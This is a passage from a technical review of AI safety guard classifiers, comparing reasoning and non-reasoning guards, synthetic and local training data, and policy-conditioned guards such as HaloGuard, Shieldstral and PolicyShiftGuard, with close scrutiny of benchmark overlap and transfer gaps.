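The Llama row is the best evidence about reasoning, and the difference is negligible. Na treats the large T5 difference as secondary, because models of that type may have a separate problem with generating long outputs. LeanGuard also scored slightly higher than the published GuardReasoner models, which got 82.05 at 1 billion parameters and 82.50 at 3 billion. This shows that a small guard without reasoning can be good enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because LeanGuard also has a different architecture and newer pretraining.

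Na also tested whether the reasoning influenced the verdict. When the reasoning guard wrote new reasoning chains for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed in only 5.08% of cases. A simple classifier applied to the guard's internal state was about as confident that a text was harmful near the start of the chain as at the end. Both results suggest that the guard usually reaches its verdict early and then writes a justification for it.

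The difference matters when false alarms must be rare. With the threshold set to flag 1% of benign items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na attributes this gap to the reasoning guard giving nearly every text a probability close to 0 or 1, which makes borderline cases hard to rank.

However, the main comparison does not separate tests drawn from familiar sources from tests drawn from new ones. Islam and colleagues note that GuardReasoner's training data include Aegis, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. At least five of Na's 13 tests come from those sources. Na reports the Llama comparison only as an overall average, so reasoning could have helped on new sources and hurt on familiar ones without changing the average.

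### Whether the two results conflict

Roblox's and Na's measurements differ little, even though the Roblox caption and Na's conclusion contradict each other. Removing reasoning made almost no difference to Na's Llama guard and lowered the Roblox guard's scores by about half a point on its out-of-domain sets.

The two experiments also use reasoning differently. Roblox uses it mainly as training material. In the developers' speed test, a typical check produced only 20 tokens (words or parts of words), too few for a long rationale. Na's reasoning guard writes out its full chain of reasoning, roughly 100 tokens, before every verdict. It is possible that an 8-billion-parameter model learns something useful from training on rationales but gains nothing from writing them out during use.

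The kinds of novelty also differ. Roblox's guard receives a taxonomy with each text, and its developers wanted it to work with taxonomies it had not seen. Na's models learn fixed labels without a written policy. Some of Na's tests come from new sources with somewhat different labelling rules, but none requires the guard to apply an unfamiliar written rule.

Reasoning may help most with policies that have several steps or combined conditions. Na predicts a benefit for these policies, and the paired-rule test by Sadhu and colleagues supports this prediction. In that test, a general model did far better when it could reason first.

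Even when written reasoning is useful, longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make a guard more accurate. Li and colleagues trained several versions of their guard from Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. A version rewarded mainly for correct safe or unsafe verdicts wrote an average of 1,374 words on the familiar datasets. The final version, which was first trained on worked examples and was also rewarded for naming the right category, averaged 78 words. Accuracy on the four new datasets was almost the same, at 92.98% for the longer-writing version and 93.11% for the final one. Li and colleagues didn't train a version that wrote no reasoning, so these results can't show whether the shorter reasoning was necessary.

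### Reading a train-by-test table

Islam and colleagues distinguish more clearly than Na does between test data from datasets used in training and test data from other datasets. They trained their guard, LR-Guard, on one of three datasets at a time and tested each version on all three.

LR-Guard has 8 billion parameters and learns from ARBITER, a guard that reasons in writing. ARBITER writes out the most plausible harmless reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, then a comparison of the two. LR-Guard replaces these three texts with 32 special tokens at the end of the prompt, using eight for each reading and 16 for the comparison. Training pushes LR-Guard's internal states at those positions towards the states ARBITER has while writing the corresponding text. LR-Guard processes all 32 tokens in a single pass, and a separate component can reconstruct the written reasoning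 if an operator asks for it.

These are LR-Guard's F1 scores on prompts, with represented data in bold:

| Training data | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuard test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | **88.0** | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuard | 82.3 | **88.9** | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | **83.7** |

The usual transfer gap is the difference between one guard's scores across a row. The guard trained on Aegis 2.0 scores 88.0 on that dataset's test and 70.4 on ToxicChat, a gap of 17.6 points. But ToxicChat may be a harder test, and its much smaller share of harmful prompts lowers F1.

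Within a column, the test stays the same and only the training data change. On ToxicChat, the guard trained on ToxicChat scores 83.7, 13.3 points higher than the one trained on Aegis 2.0. Training on data that represent the test therefore removes 13.3 points of the 17.6-point gap. The other 4.3 points probably reflect the test itself.

Unfamiliar prompts explain only part of those 13.3 points, because training on ToxicChat also teaches the guard how the dataset's annotators label prompts and how few of the prompts are harmful. GuardReasoner-8B, which was trained on ToxicChat mixed with other data, scored only 74.8 on ToxicChat. The guard trained on ToxicChat alone may therefore have gained from specialising in one set of labelling rules.

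The columns also show that transfer isn't symmetrical. On the WildGuard test, guards trained on Aegis 2.0 score 6.0 points lower than those trained on WildGuard, and guards trained on ToxicChat score 15.1 points lower. ToxicChat is a small dataset with few harmful prompts, so a guard trained on it may learn less about harm in general. That makes the three training sources hard to compare without matching their size.

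Averaging the three bold cells and the six others separately lets us compare guards with and without reasoning. Islam and colleagues report results for two sizes of LEG, a lightweight guard that doesn't reason.

| Guard | Reasoning | Average on represented data | Average on transfer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR-Guard | Internal | 86.9 | 76.3 |
| ARBITER | Written | 86.2 | 76.4 |
| LEG, large | None | 84.6 | 73.0 |
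| LEG, base | None | 80.7 | 71.0 |

ARBITER and LR-Guard score almost the same on transfer data, so writing the reasoning out brought no clear benefit over keeping it internal. Reasoning may still help, because LR-Guard learned from ARBITER's reasoning. Both beat the larger version of LEG by more than 3 points on transfer data, but LEG is also a much lighter model. The larger LEG scored 3.9 points higher than the smaller one on represented data, but only 2.0 points higher on transfer data.

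Guards trained on Aegis 2.0 allow a closer comparison. Llama 3.1 AegisGuard, which gives no written reasoning, scored 86.8 on Aegis 2.0 and 82.1 on WildGuard. A reasoning guard also based on Llama 3.1 scored 85.7 and 83.4, and ARBITER, another reasoning guard, scored 87.2 and 84.2. The reasoning guards therefore beat AegisGuard by 1.3 and 2.1 points on WildGuard, the new source, but on Aegis 2.0 the first was 1.1 points behind it and ARBITER only 0.4 ahead. The guards' training methods differ in other ways and this is only one pair of datasets, but the results suggest that written reasoning may help slightly with new sources, an effect that Na's overall average wouldn't show.

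Islam and colleagues also tested the WildGuard-trained version on WildJailbreak, where it caught 96.7% of the jailbreaks. They count this as an out-of-domain result, but the jailbreaks in both datasets came from a method called WildTeaming. The test prompts may have been new to the guard, but it had trained on many others made the same way.

ARBITER did slightly better than AegisGuard on the new source, but it would be slow to run on every message. On an H100, it took 9.4 seconds to reach a decision on a single prompt, compared with 0.07 seconds for LR-Guard.

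## Training data generated to cover more ground

Roblox's guard lost far more accuracy without its synthetic training data than without its written rationales. This suggests that another way to prepare a guard for unfamiliar text is to generate training examples in so many subjects, disguises and languages that less of the text it receives is new. HaloGuard 1.0, an input guard from July 2026 with versions of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, is a systematic attempt to do this.

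### From a rulebook to 1.26 million prompts

HaloGuard's developers wrote the rules first and generated the data from them:

1. They wrote a rulebook of 46 policies, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on harmless ones such as cooking and programming. The policies divide into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists the words it shares with legitimate requests and the harmless topics closest to it. For arson, the words include "accelerant" and the topics include fire investigation.
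2. Language models wrote a harmful prompt for each subcategory together with a benign one on the same topic, using similar words. They imitated the length and tone of real prompts, many of them from public safety datasets.
3. The developers disguised some prompts with role play, false claims of authority or encodings such as Base64. They disguised benign prompts in the same ways, so that a disguise alone would not reveal the label.
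4. Other models translated the harmful prompts and their benign partners into 46 languages.
5. Automatic checks removed refusals, garbled translations and prompts that no longer matched their label. Each harmful prompt stayed in the same data split as its benign partner and their translations, so the developers never tested the guard on the partner of a prompt it had trained on.
6. The developers counted the examples in each subcategory and generated more where there were too few. They also trace the guard's failures back to a subcategory and add data there. In a weekly contest, outsiders attack the guard for four days and the developers retrain it over the next three.

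The result was 1,259,451 prompts. About 35% are harmful, 48% are benign but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are ordinary requests.

Astroware's model card, *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, illustrates the kind of contrast the guard has to learn. One prompt asks how to make chlorine gas at home to hurt people in an office. In the other, a history student asks what the OPCW, the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, concluded about chlorine attacks in Syria. The guard gives the first a 99% probability of being unsafe and the second 2%. A guard that flagged every mention of chlorine gas would misclassify the second prompt. But this pair is fairly easy, because the words "hurt people" are enough to tell the two prompts apart.

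The developers don't report scores for the base models or for a version trained without the benign partners, so it is unclear how much the method contributes. The closest comparison to a base model comes from Astroware's earlier guard, *Halo4B-guard-alpha*, which is Qwen3Guard-4B trained further on the company's generated data. This training raised average F1 by only 0.78 points, from 85.76 to 86.54, though Qwen3Guard-4B was already a good guard and had less room to improve. HaloGuard 1.0-4B scores over 5 points higher than the earlier guard, but it has a newer base model.

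### Which of the seven benchmarks were new

HaloGuard's averages are well above Qwen3Guard's, but the developers used training data from four of the seven benchmarks.

| Test set (prompts) | Training half in HaloGuard's data | Qwen3Guard-0.6B, strict | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | HaloGuard-0.8B | HaloGuard-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Yes | 90.8 | 91.4 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Yes | 85.0 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 89.2 |
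| ToxicChat | Yes | 65.1 | 68.9 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| WildGuard | Yes | 87.7 | 88.9 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| OpenAI moderation set | Not listed | 66.5 | 68.8 | 83.7 | 87.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Not listed | 99.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | Not listed | 98.7 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 99.2 |
| Average F1 | | 84.7 | 86.2 | 90.9 | 92.1 |

The developers took 49,550 records from WildGuard, 30,006 from Aegis 2.0, 5,082 from ToxicChat and 2,576 from the original Aegis, and used them to set the style of generated prompts and as difficult examples. They say they never used the test halves of these datasets, but they don't publish an overlap search like the one for HiveTraceGuard-Pro. The other three benchmarks probably come from sources that are new to the model, though another 38,620 training records come from collections that the developers don't name.

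Nearly every guard in the table scores close to 100 on two of those three sets, so only the OpenAI set is an informative test of transfer to a new source. HaloGuard-0.8B does well on it, scoring 83.7, slightly above the 82.1 that the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives for ShieldGemma-9B, a guard more than ten times its size. However, the test isn't completely independent of training, because the developers checked their English benchmark scores at every major round of training and changed the mix of training data in response.

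Qwen3Guard-0.6B's scores are much more uneven, at 90.8 on Aegis and 65.1 on ToxicChat. Most of this 25.7-point gap comes from the strict setting, which counts "controversial" prompts as unsafe, rather than from a failure to recognise harm in ToxicChat. With the loose setting, the guard scores 76.9 on Aegis and 77.7 on ToxicChat. Using Qwen3Guard-0.6B's better setting for each test shrinks HaloGuard-0.8B's lead in the average from 6.2 points to 2.8. HaloGuard's steadier scores may come as much from training on both datasets as from its wider coverage.

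The 4-billion-parameter version's error rates are also unclear. The technical report's abstract gives a false-positive rate of 3.5%, but its main results table gives 4.7%, with a miss rate of 7.7%. Astroware's model card, *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, uses the higher false-positive rate and suggests that the lower one may be a mistake. But a later table in the technical report also gives 3.5%, with a miss rate of 9.6%. Both pairs of rates fit an F1 of about 92, so they may come from different thresholds or different versions of the model. The smaller guard flags 4.3% of benign prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones, so the larger one either misses fewer harmful prompts or raises fewer false alarms, depending on which table is right.

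### When developers relabel their own failures

HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which the guard disagreed with an English benchmark. They judged 731 (51.5%) to be benchmark errors, 648 to be guard errors, and 41 to be ambiguous. After they corrected the labels, the 0.8-billion-parameter guard's F1 rose from 0.909 to 0.953 and its miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

Some of the corrections are easy to accept. The benchmarks had labelled "Write a plan for world domination" and a request for a joke about men as harmful. Other corrections depend on a platform's policy. The developers relabelled a Spanish question about how to stalk someone's Facebook photos as harmless, reasoning that looking at public photos is legal, but a platform with strict privacy rules might reasonably keep the original label.

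The developers judged every case by HaloGuard's own rulebook. They blamed the benchmark for 77% of the harmful prompts the guard had apparently missed, but for only 3% of its false alarms. They explain this difference by saying that cautious annotators label borderline prompts as harmful. A rulebook more permissive than the benchmarks' policies would produce the same pattern.

Reviewing only the failures creates a further bias, because correcting their labels can only raise the score. If a label is wrong and the guard's output matches it, the item counts as a success and nobody reviews it. HaloGuard may have many such items, because it trained on data from four of the benchmarks and could have learned their annotators' habits. The developers call the corrected score a conservative lower bound because they hadn't reviewed every failure, but that doesn't account for undetected label errors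 among the successes.

A fairer review would give outside reviewers a random sample of all the items, including those the guard got right, without showing them the guard's verdicts. HaloGuard's developers don't say who the reviewers were or how often they agreed. They also describe the guard's real errors as useful training signal. If they train on those errors, even as paraphrases, later scores on the same benchmarks will no longer be independent of the training data.

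### HaloGuard in other languages

An early version of HaloGuard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, because the developers had translated only the harmful prompts. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Also translating the harmless prompts paired with them reduced this problem, but the guard still flags most harmless prompts in two of the language groups.

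| Language group | Benign flagged, 0.8B, % | Harmful missed, 0.8B, % | F1, 0.8B | Benign flagged, 4B, % | F1, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 87.1 | 16.1 | 90.3 |
| European and Semitic | 16.2 | 1.0 | 89.8 | 12.7 | 91.6 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 86.4 | 17.6 | 88.6 |
| Arabic script | 22.9 | 2.0 | 85.9 | 17.8 | 88.2 |
| Indic | 68.5 | 5.8 | 66.2 | 60.7 | 67.0 |
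| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 8.7 | 66.6 | 52.6 | 68.4 |

The error rates imply that about 43% of the prompts are harmful, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of about 60. In the two weakest groups, the smaller guard scores only 6 or 7 points higher.

The developers' commentary makes the other groups look worse than they are. It compares each group's false-positive rate with 4.3%, the English figure from the seven benchmarks, and concludes that every group is far above English. On the test used for the other groups, the English rate was 22.1%. The guard's false-positive rate is almost as low for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic-script prompts as it is for English on that test, and it is lower for the European group.

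The test also covers fewer languages than the table suggests. It is almost certainly the same evaluation as PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark in 17 languages. The developers present it as a separate, internal evaluation and find it reassuring that the two give identical averages, 86.1 for the smaller guard and 88.0 for the larger. Weighting each language group's results by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts gives exactly those averages, and the published false-positive averages too. PolyGuardPrompts has only one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai, so the guard's accuracy in Tamil, Bengali or Vietnamese, and in the seven African languages it trained on, is unknown.

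PolyGuardPrompts isn't fully new to HaloGuard either, because it derives from WildGuard's data and HaloGuard's listed sources include those 49,550 WildGuard records. The developers still call it out-of-distribution, saying their data doesn't derive from WildGuard's. HaloGuard-0.8B scores 87.1 on the English part of PolyGuardPrompts but 95.9 on WildGuard's test set, and the developers don't explain the difference. Other strong guards score close to 87.1 on WildGuard's test set.

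The two model cards repeat the figures in the table, but the card for the 4-billion-parameter version also has a paragraph that shows the opposite pattern. In that paragraph, the smaller guard misses 52.3% of harmful prompts in Indic languages and 66.7% in Southeast Asian languages, and its average false-positive rate is 1.9%. The technical report supports the table. The paragraph may describe an earlier model or a higher threshold. If only the threshold changed, the guard can't separate harmful prompts from benign ones well in these languages at either setting.

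The developers blame thin coverage, saying that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups have the smallest shares of harmful training prompts, but their data table contradicts this. Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 26.7% in the European group and 25.4% in the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group. The amount of data per language is also about the same as in the European group. A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to make a guard miss harm than flag harmless text. Poor translations or the base model's weaker performance in Hindi and Thai could also be responsible, but the developers didn't test either.

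### A small classifier for one country

Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LIONGUARD 2*, took nearly the opposite approach. They built a guard for Singapore, where people mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in the same sentence, and trained it on only 26,207 texts, 20,333 of them real comments from local forums. The trained part has 0.85 million parameters and takes under two minutes to retrain, but it needs a much larger OpenAI model to convert each text into an embedding first.

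LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.1 on the Singlish (Singaporean English) part of RabakBench, a local benchmark, compared with 60.6 for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. It scored 87.8 and 78.4 on Chinese and Malay, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language. On Tamil it scored 66.6, below Llama Guard 4's 73.0. The same researchers built LionGuard 2 and RabakBench using the same taxonomy, so the benchmark tests LionGuard 2 on a familiar policy and Llama Guard 4 on a new one.

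Local training data mattered more than model size. With the same classifier design, training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets alone and 81.5 for both. Quantity may explain some of the local data's advantage, since the final corpus has about five times as many local comments as public English texts. But when Tan and colleagues trained LlamaGuard-3-8B on local data, its score on the Singlish test rose from 55.2 to 89.8. The larger model could evidently learn Singlish and Singapore's rules but had lacked the right examples.

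Specialising has a cost outside Singapore. On the OpenAI moderation set, LionGuard 2 scored 70.5, well below LlamaGuard-3-8B's 82.2 in the same tests.

The translation experiments suggest a risk in HaloGuard's method. When the researchers added Malay and Tamil translations by GPT-4o-mini to the Singlish training data, F1 fell from 50.9 to 23.1 on RabakBench's Tamil texts and also fell on two other Tamil tests. After reading some of the translations, they suspected that GPT-4o-mini had removed the abuse or got the context wrong. HaloGuard's developers used stronger translators, and plain requests for harmful help are probably easier to translate than forum insults full of slang. The developers also used a second model to check that harmful requests stayed harmful, but in a trial with Amharic it rejected 29 of 30 translations that their own review found accurate, so they turned it off for several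 African languages.

### The same case as a chat and as an agent's record

Wider coverage can also mean showing a guard the same harm in several formats. A request to leak private data might appear as a chat message or as one step in the record of an AI agent that uses tools. *UniGuard*, from October 2026, describes a way to further train Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a guard with 0.6 billion parameters, on both formats. The researchers took 1,000 cases from WildGuard, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat and had a language model rewrite each one as longer conversations, records of a single agent and records of several agents working together, in safe and unsafe versions. This produced about 8,500 training examples.

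Besides learning the correct label, the guard learns to represent different versions of a case in similar ways. During training, each version i has a vector z(i), and its partners are the versions of the same case with the same label. The extra penalty for version i is the average, over its partners p, of

−log [ exp(z(i)·z(p)/τ) / Σ exp(z(i)·z(a)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over the other versions a in the batch and τ is a constant, 0.07. The penalty is small when a version is closer to its partners than to anything else. A safe version of the same case is not a partner, so training pushes it away. A third penalty discourages misplaced confidence.

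The training worked as intended on cases set aside from the same 1,000. Each example's nearest neighbor in the guard's internal representation came from the same case 43.1% of the time, compared with 3.0% before training and 18.1% after training without the extra penalty.

They then tested the guard on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies. *ATBench* (2026) consists of complete records of agents using tools. PolicyGuardBench, from *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025), pairs a web agent's actions with a rule, such as not submitting a form with mandatory fields left empty. DynaBench supplies a new policy with each conversation. UniGuard's main training data contains no such policies, so the last two benchmarks differ from it in rules as well as format.

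| Guard | ATBench, F1 | PolicyGuardBench, F1 | DynaBench, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B (starting model) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| UniGuard-0.6B without the extra penalty | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 |
| AgentDoG-4B (trained on agent records) | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B (trained on PolicyGuardBench) | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
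| Flagging everything | about 66.7 | about 59.6 | Unknown |

The average gain over the starting model is 45 points, but the last row makes it much less impressive. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes ATBench as having 250 safe and 250 unsafe records. If UniGuard's test used that version, flagging every record would have matched its score. In PolicyGuardBench, 42.4% of the pairs Wen and colleagues collected are violations, so UniGuard beats flagging every pair by only about 5 points.

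The starting model's F1 of 9.8 means it caught only about 5% of the unsafe agent records. Training made the guard flag many more of them, but it is unclear whether the guard also became better at telling unsafe records from safe ones, because the researchers report F1 without precision or recall. The 20-point drop in F1 without the extra penalty is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a guard could lose that much by flagging fewer items, even if it ranked them just as well.

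Differences in test set-up can also change scores as much as training does. DynaGuard-4B scored 59.3 on PolicyGuardBench in these tests, about what it would score by flagging everything, but 77.0 in the tests by Li, Zhao and Xiao.

Training on the new formats did little harm on familiar ones, lowering F1 by an average of 0.35 points across eight sets of ordinary prompts and responses. Larger versions of UniGuard, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, gained at most about 1 point on any of the three new benchmarks.

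ATBench is only partly an unseen format, because UniGuard trained on thousands of agent records written in other styles. F1 on ATBench fell by 4 points when the researchers removed the single-agent records from training, and by 3 when they removed the multi-agent records. They didn't train a version with both kinds removed, so they didn't test whether a guard trained only on chats could recognise the same harm in an agent's actions.

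## Policies written as questions at the time of use

No training set can include every rule that an operator might later write, so Shieldstral takes the rule as a question along with each text. Shieldstral is the 3-billion-parameter guard that flagged a third of the harmless random posts in the Bluesky tests. Mistral released it in August 2026, and Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues describe it in *Shieldstral* (2026).

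### One question, one score

Each input has an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes/no question, and the content to judge, which can be text, an image or both. In the example in Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0*, the instruction is to apply a low tolerance threshold, the question is whether the content promotes physical violence, and the content is an exchange in which an assistant agrees to help a user hurt someone.

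Shieldstral reads all of this in one pass and gives a raw score to each of the two possible answers, z_yes and z_no. It then converts them into a safety score between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose the raw scores for the question about violence are z_yes = 2.0 and z_no = 0.5. Then s = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the answer is "yes". For a question about self-harm, the same text might get z_yes = −1.0 and z_no = 1.5, so s = 0.08 and the answer is "no". The value of s depends only on the difference between the two raw scores, and it is 0.5 when they are equal.

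A one-sentence question leaves out most of the detail in a long policy, so an operator has to break the policy into questions or fit its definitions into the instruction. Majumdar and colleagues count 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy and 26,298 in Meta's. In their tests of general models on Bluesky posts, adding detailed rules to the short label descriptions roughly halved the share of posts flagged.

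### Training pairs with opposite answers

Shieldstral's training data has 54.1 million samples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million synthetic texts and 4.5 million with images. Each sample pairs a piece of content with a question, so the number of distinct texts is much smaller.

Public datasets are labeled with different definitions of "harmful", so the developers wrote separate instructions for each one, matching the strictness of its labels. Jailbreak datasets got strict instructions, general toxicity datasets got moderate ones, and response-quality datasets got lenient ones. The guard can therefore learn that a borderline text is "yes" under one standard and "no" under another, instead of treating the disagreement as noise.

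The wording of an instruction may also reveal which dataset an item came from, and the guard could then reproduce the habits of that dataset's annotators. That would raise its score on the dataset's test half but wouldn't help an operator with new content. The developers removed items whose labels differed from another language model's classification, which corrects mistakes but may also discard genuine differences in policy.

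They then paired each harmful text with several questions. An invented example shows the pattern:

| Text | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell the pensioners their accounts are frozen and get their card numbers." | Is this message unsafe? | Yes |
| The same | Does it encourage crime? | Yes |
| The same | Does it encourage fraud? | Yes |
| The same | Does it encourage breaking into computer systems? | No |

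To create the synthetic data, a language model rewrote a harmless text so that it violated one category but not a closely related one. The model also wrote a question about each category. The categories came from a training taxonomy with 73 leaf categories, the most specific level.

As in Augmented Policy Training, the same text can have opposite correct answers depending on the rule, which penalises a guard that ignores the rule. A guard that only separated harmful texts from harmless ones would answer "yes" to all four questions above and get the last one wrong. About 30% of the image questions are also reversed, such as "Is this image safe from violence?", so "yes" doesn't always mean that something is wrong.

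The guard can still take another shortcut with these pairs by matching the topic of the question to the topic of the text, because the "no" text is harmful for a different reason. Real policies often differ in what they permit within a topic. Augmented Policy Training addressed this by rewriting category definitions. *CoPE* (2025), which introduces a small model for labelling content, describes a related method called Contradictory Example Training. The method uses training policies that give contradictory rules for similar content, so the model has to read the policy to find the right answer.

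### What the two benchmark averages measure

Shieldstral has an average F1 of 84.9% on text benchmarks, the same as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is nearly seven times its size. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* states that all the evaluation samples were held out from training. If that separation worked, the model didn't train directly on the test items, but it may have trained on other data from the same sources. Several of the benchmarks, including WildGuard, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, have public training sets, and the technical report describes its text sources by type without listing them. The average therefore can't be split into results on sources seen in training and results on new ones.

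The results by language show a transfer problem. Shieldstral's F1 on prompts falls from 91.4 in English to 77.9 in Arabic and 55.5 in Indonesian. The score of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also falls from English to Indonesian, but by only 9.2 points, compared with 35.9 for Shieldstral. On responses, Shieldstral scores higher in Indonesian (94.1) than in English (88.4), so its weakness in Indonesian is specific to prompts.

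On images, with or without text, Shieldstral averages 83.8% across only three benchmarks, ahead of the 7-billion-parameter OmniGuard at 77.6%. Shieldstral leads on two of them, while LlavaGuard-7B has the highest score, 81.4%, on the benchmark its own developers made. Shieldstral's developers don't establish whether the three benchmarks' sources were new to their guard.

### A new taxonomy and a familiar kind of test

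Shieldstral's developers built a separate test of whether it adapts to new policies. They designed a second taxonomy with 52 leaf categories, grouped into 26 subcategories and 12 broad classes, and wrote one fixed question for each of the 90 entries. A language model then rewrote each harmless source text in two ways, one that violated the target category and one that violated its sibling category. The guard receives the target category's question with each version and should answer "yes" only for the first.

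Shieldstral's F1 on this test is 91.3%. The test was built with different language models and source texts from the training data, and none of its leaf categories exactly matches one in the training taxonomy. The final guard scored lower, at 88.7%, on a validation set generated by the same models as the training data, so there is no sign that it depends on one generator's style.

The test measures transfer to new category names and boundaries, mostly within familiar subjects. The technical report says that 10 of the test's 12 broad classes have a loose counterpart in training, but its comparison of the taxonomies matches all 12 to training classes. Drug crimes, for example, fall under the broader training class for criminal activity.

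The rewriting method also resembles the one used in training, and may make the test easier. The language model was instructed to leave out any terms related to the target category when writing the sibling version. If it complied, a guard could often find the right answer by checking whether the text's vocabulary fits the question. ShieldGemma-9B, a 2024 guard without this training, outscored Shieldstral in all six leaf categories of physical harm, but scored 39.2 on erotic content to Shieldstral's 94.2.

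Both versions of every text are harmful, so the test can't measure false alarms on harmless text. A guard could score 91.3% here and still flag a third of ordinary posts. The test also disadvantages guards with a fixed taxonomy, because they can't use the question and will tend to flag both versions.

The developers' comparison of training stages, which uses the validation set, suggests that the synthetic pairs contributed less than the rise in F1 implies.

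| Version | Precision, % | Recall, % | F1, % | "No" items answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 | about 8% |
| Public and synthetic data | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 | about half |
| Final merged guard | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | about 13% |
| Answering "yes" every time | about 63 | 100 | about 77 | all |

The last column and the last row are inferred from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which imply that the correct answer is "yes" for 62–64% of the items. Answering "yes" every time would score about 16 points higher than the 61.1 for public data alone, which the developers present as evidence of generalisation to unseen policies. Adding the synthetic data raised F1 by 23 points, mostly by making the guard answer "yes" far more often. With that data added, the guard got about half of the sibling items wrong, although the pairs were meant to teach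 it those cases.

The final guard is a weighted combination of three models' parameters: 60% from the version with synthetic data, 30% from the version without it, and 10% from a general instruction-following model. Merging cut wrong "yes" answers to about 13% while keeping most of the recall. Some of the improvement may come from a better effective threshold.

### Keeping the image and changing the rule

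*PolicyShiftGuard*, from July 2026, describes a stricter test, in which the content stays the same while the rule about what is allowed changes. Its benchmark has 2,000 items made from 265 images, with policies for settings such as social media, medical education and online shops. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a clear face or an identity card. A program then applied each policy's rule to the majority answer, so an image's label changes only when the rule does.

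The privacy policies illustrate how the correct label can flip:

| Image | Social media policy (in training) | Street-map policy (in training) | Identity-check policy (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie | Pass | Block | Block |
| Passport | Block | Block | Pass |

The benchmark has two halves of 1,000 items each. The Adaptive split uses 16 policies that also appear in the guard's training data, and the Shift split uses 12 held-out policies. All the test images are new to the guard. In terms of policy, then, the Adaptive split is represented data and the Shift split is transfer data. Most other tests of adaptable guards don't separate the two this clearly.

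Ordinary F1 is a poor measure here, because half of the items in each split should be blocked, and a guard that blocked everything would score 66.7. The researchers therefore added the Policy Shift Score (PSS), which they calculate as follows:

1. Group the items that have the same image and the same risk category.
2. In each group, list every pair of items with opposite correct labels.
3. Count a pair as correct only if the guard gets both items right.
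4. Take the share of correct pairs in each group, then average over the groups.

Suppose two policies allow an image and a third blocks it. Pairing the blocking policy with each of the others gives two pairs. A guard that correctly blocks the image under the third policy but passes it under only one of the other two gets one pair right, for a group score of 0.5. A guard that always blocks or always passes scores 0. A guard that decided each item by coin toss would score about 0.25 on average.

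| Model | Adaptive F1 | Adaptive PSS | Shift F1 | Shift PSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6 | 79.0 | 47.8 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 73.8 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (base model) | 65.9 | 2.0 | 56.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base model) | 29.0 | 9.5 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 29.2 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 55.9 |
| Blocking everything | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |

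The smaller base model shows why the second metric is useful. It almost never changed its answer correctly when the rule changed (PSS of 2.0), even though its Adaptive F1 of 65.9 looks respectable.

PolicyShiftGuard does much better on both splits, but the 3-billion-parameter version has a transfer gap of 37.8 points in F1 and 28.5 in PSS. The 7-billion-parameter version has gaps of 19.8 and 3.4 points. These gaps are unlikely to come from the Shift split being harder, because Gemini 3 Flash, a general model without this training, scored higher on Shift than on Adaptive. Gemini also beat the larger PolicyShiftGuard on Shift F1, though not on PSS.

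Much of the larger guard's F1 gap comes from the identity-check policy, which blocks every image that does not show an identity document or bank card. Every privacy policy in training blocks identity documents instead. The guard was right on 90.6% of the privacy items in the Adaptive split but only 15.3% of those in the Shift split, where Gemini was right on 92.0%. All 150 of these Shift items should apparently be blocked, because a model that never blocked anything got every one wrong. PolicyShiftGuard therefore let most of the forbidden images through, presumably because nothing in them looked sensitive.

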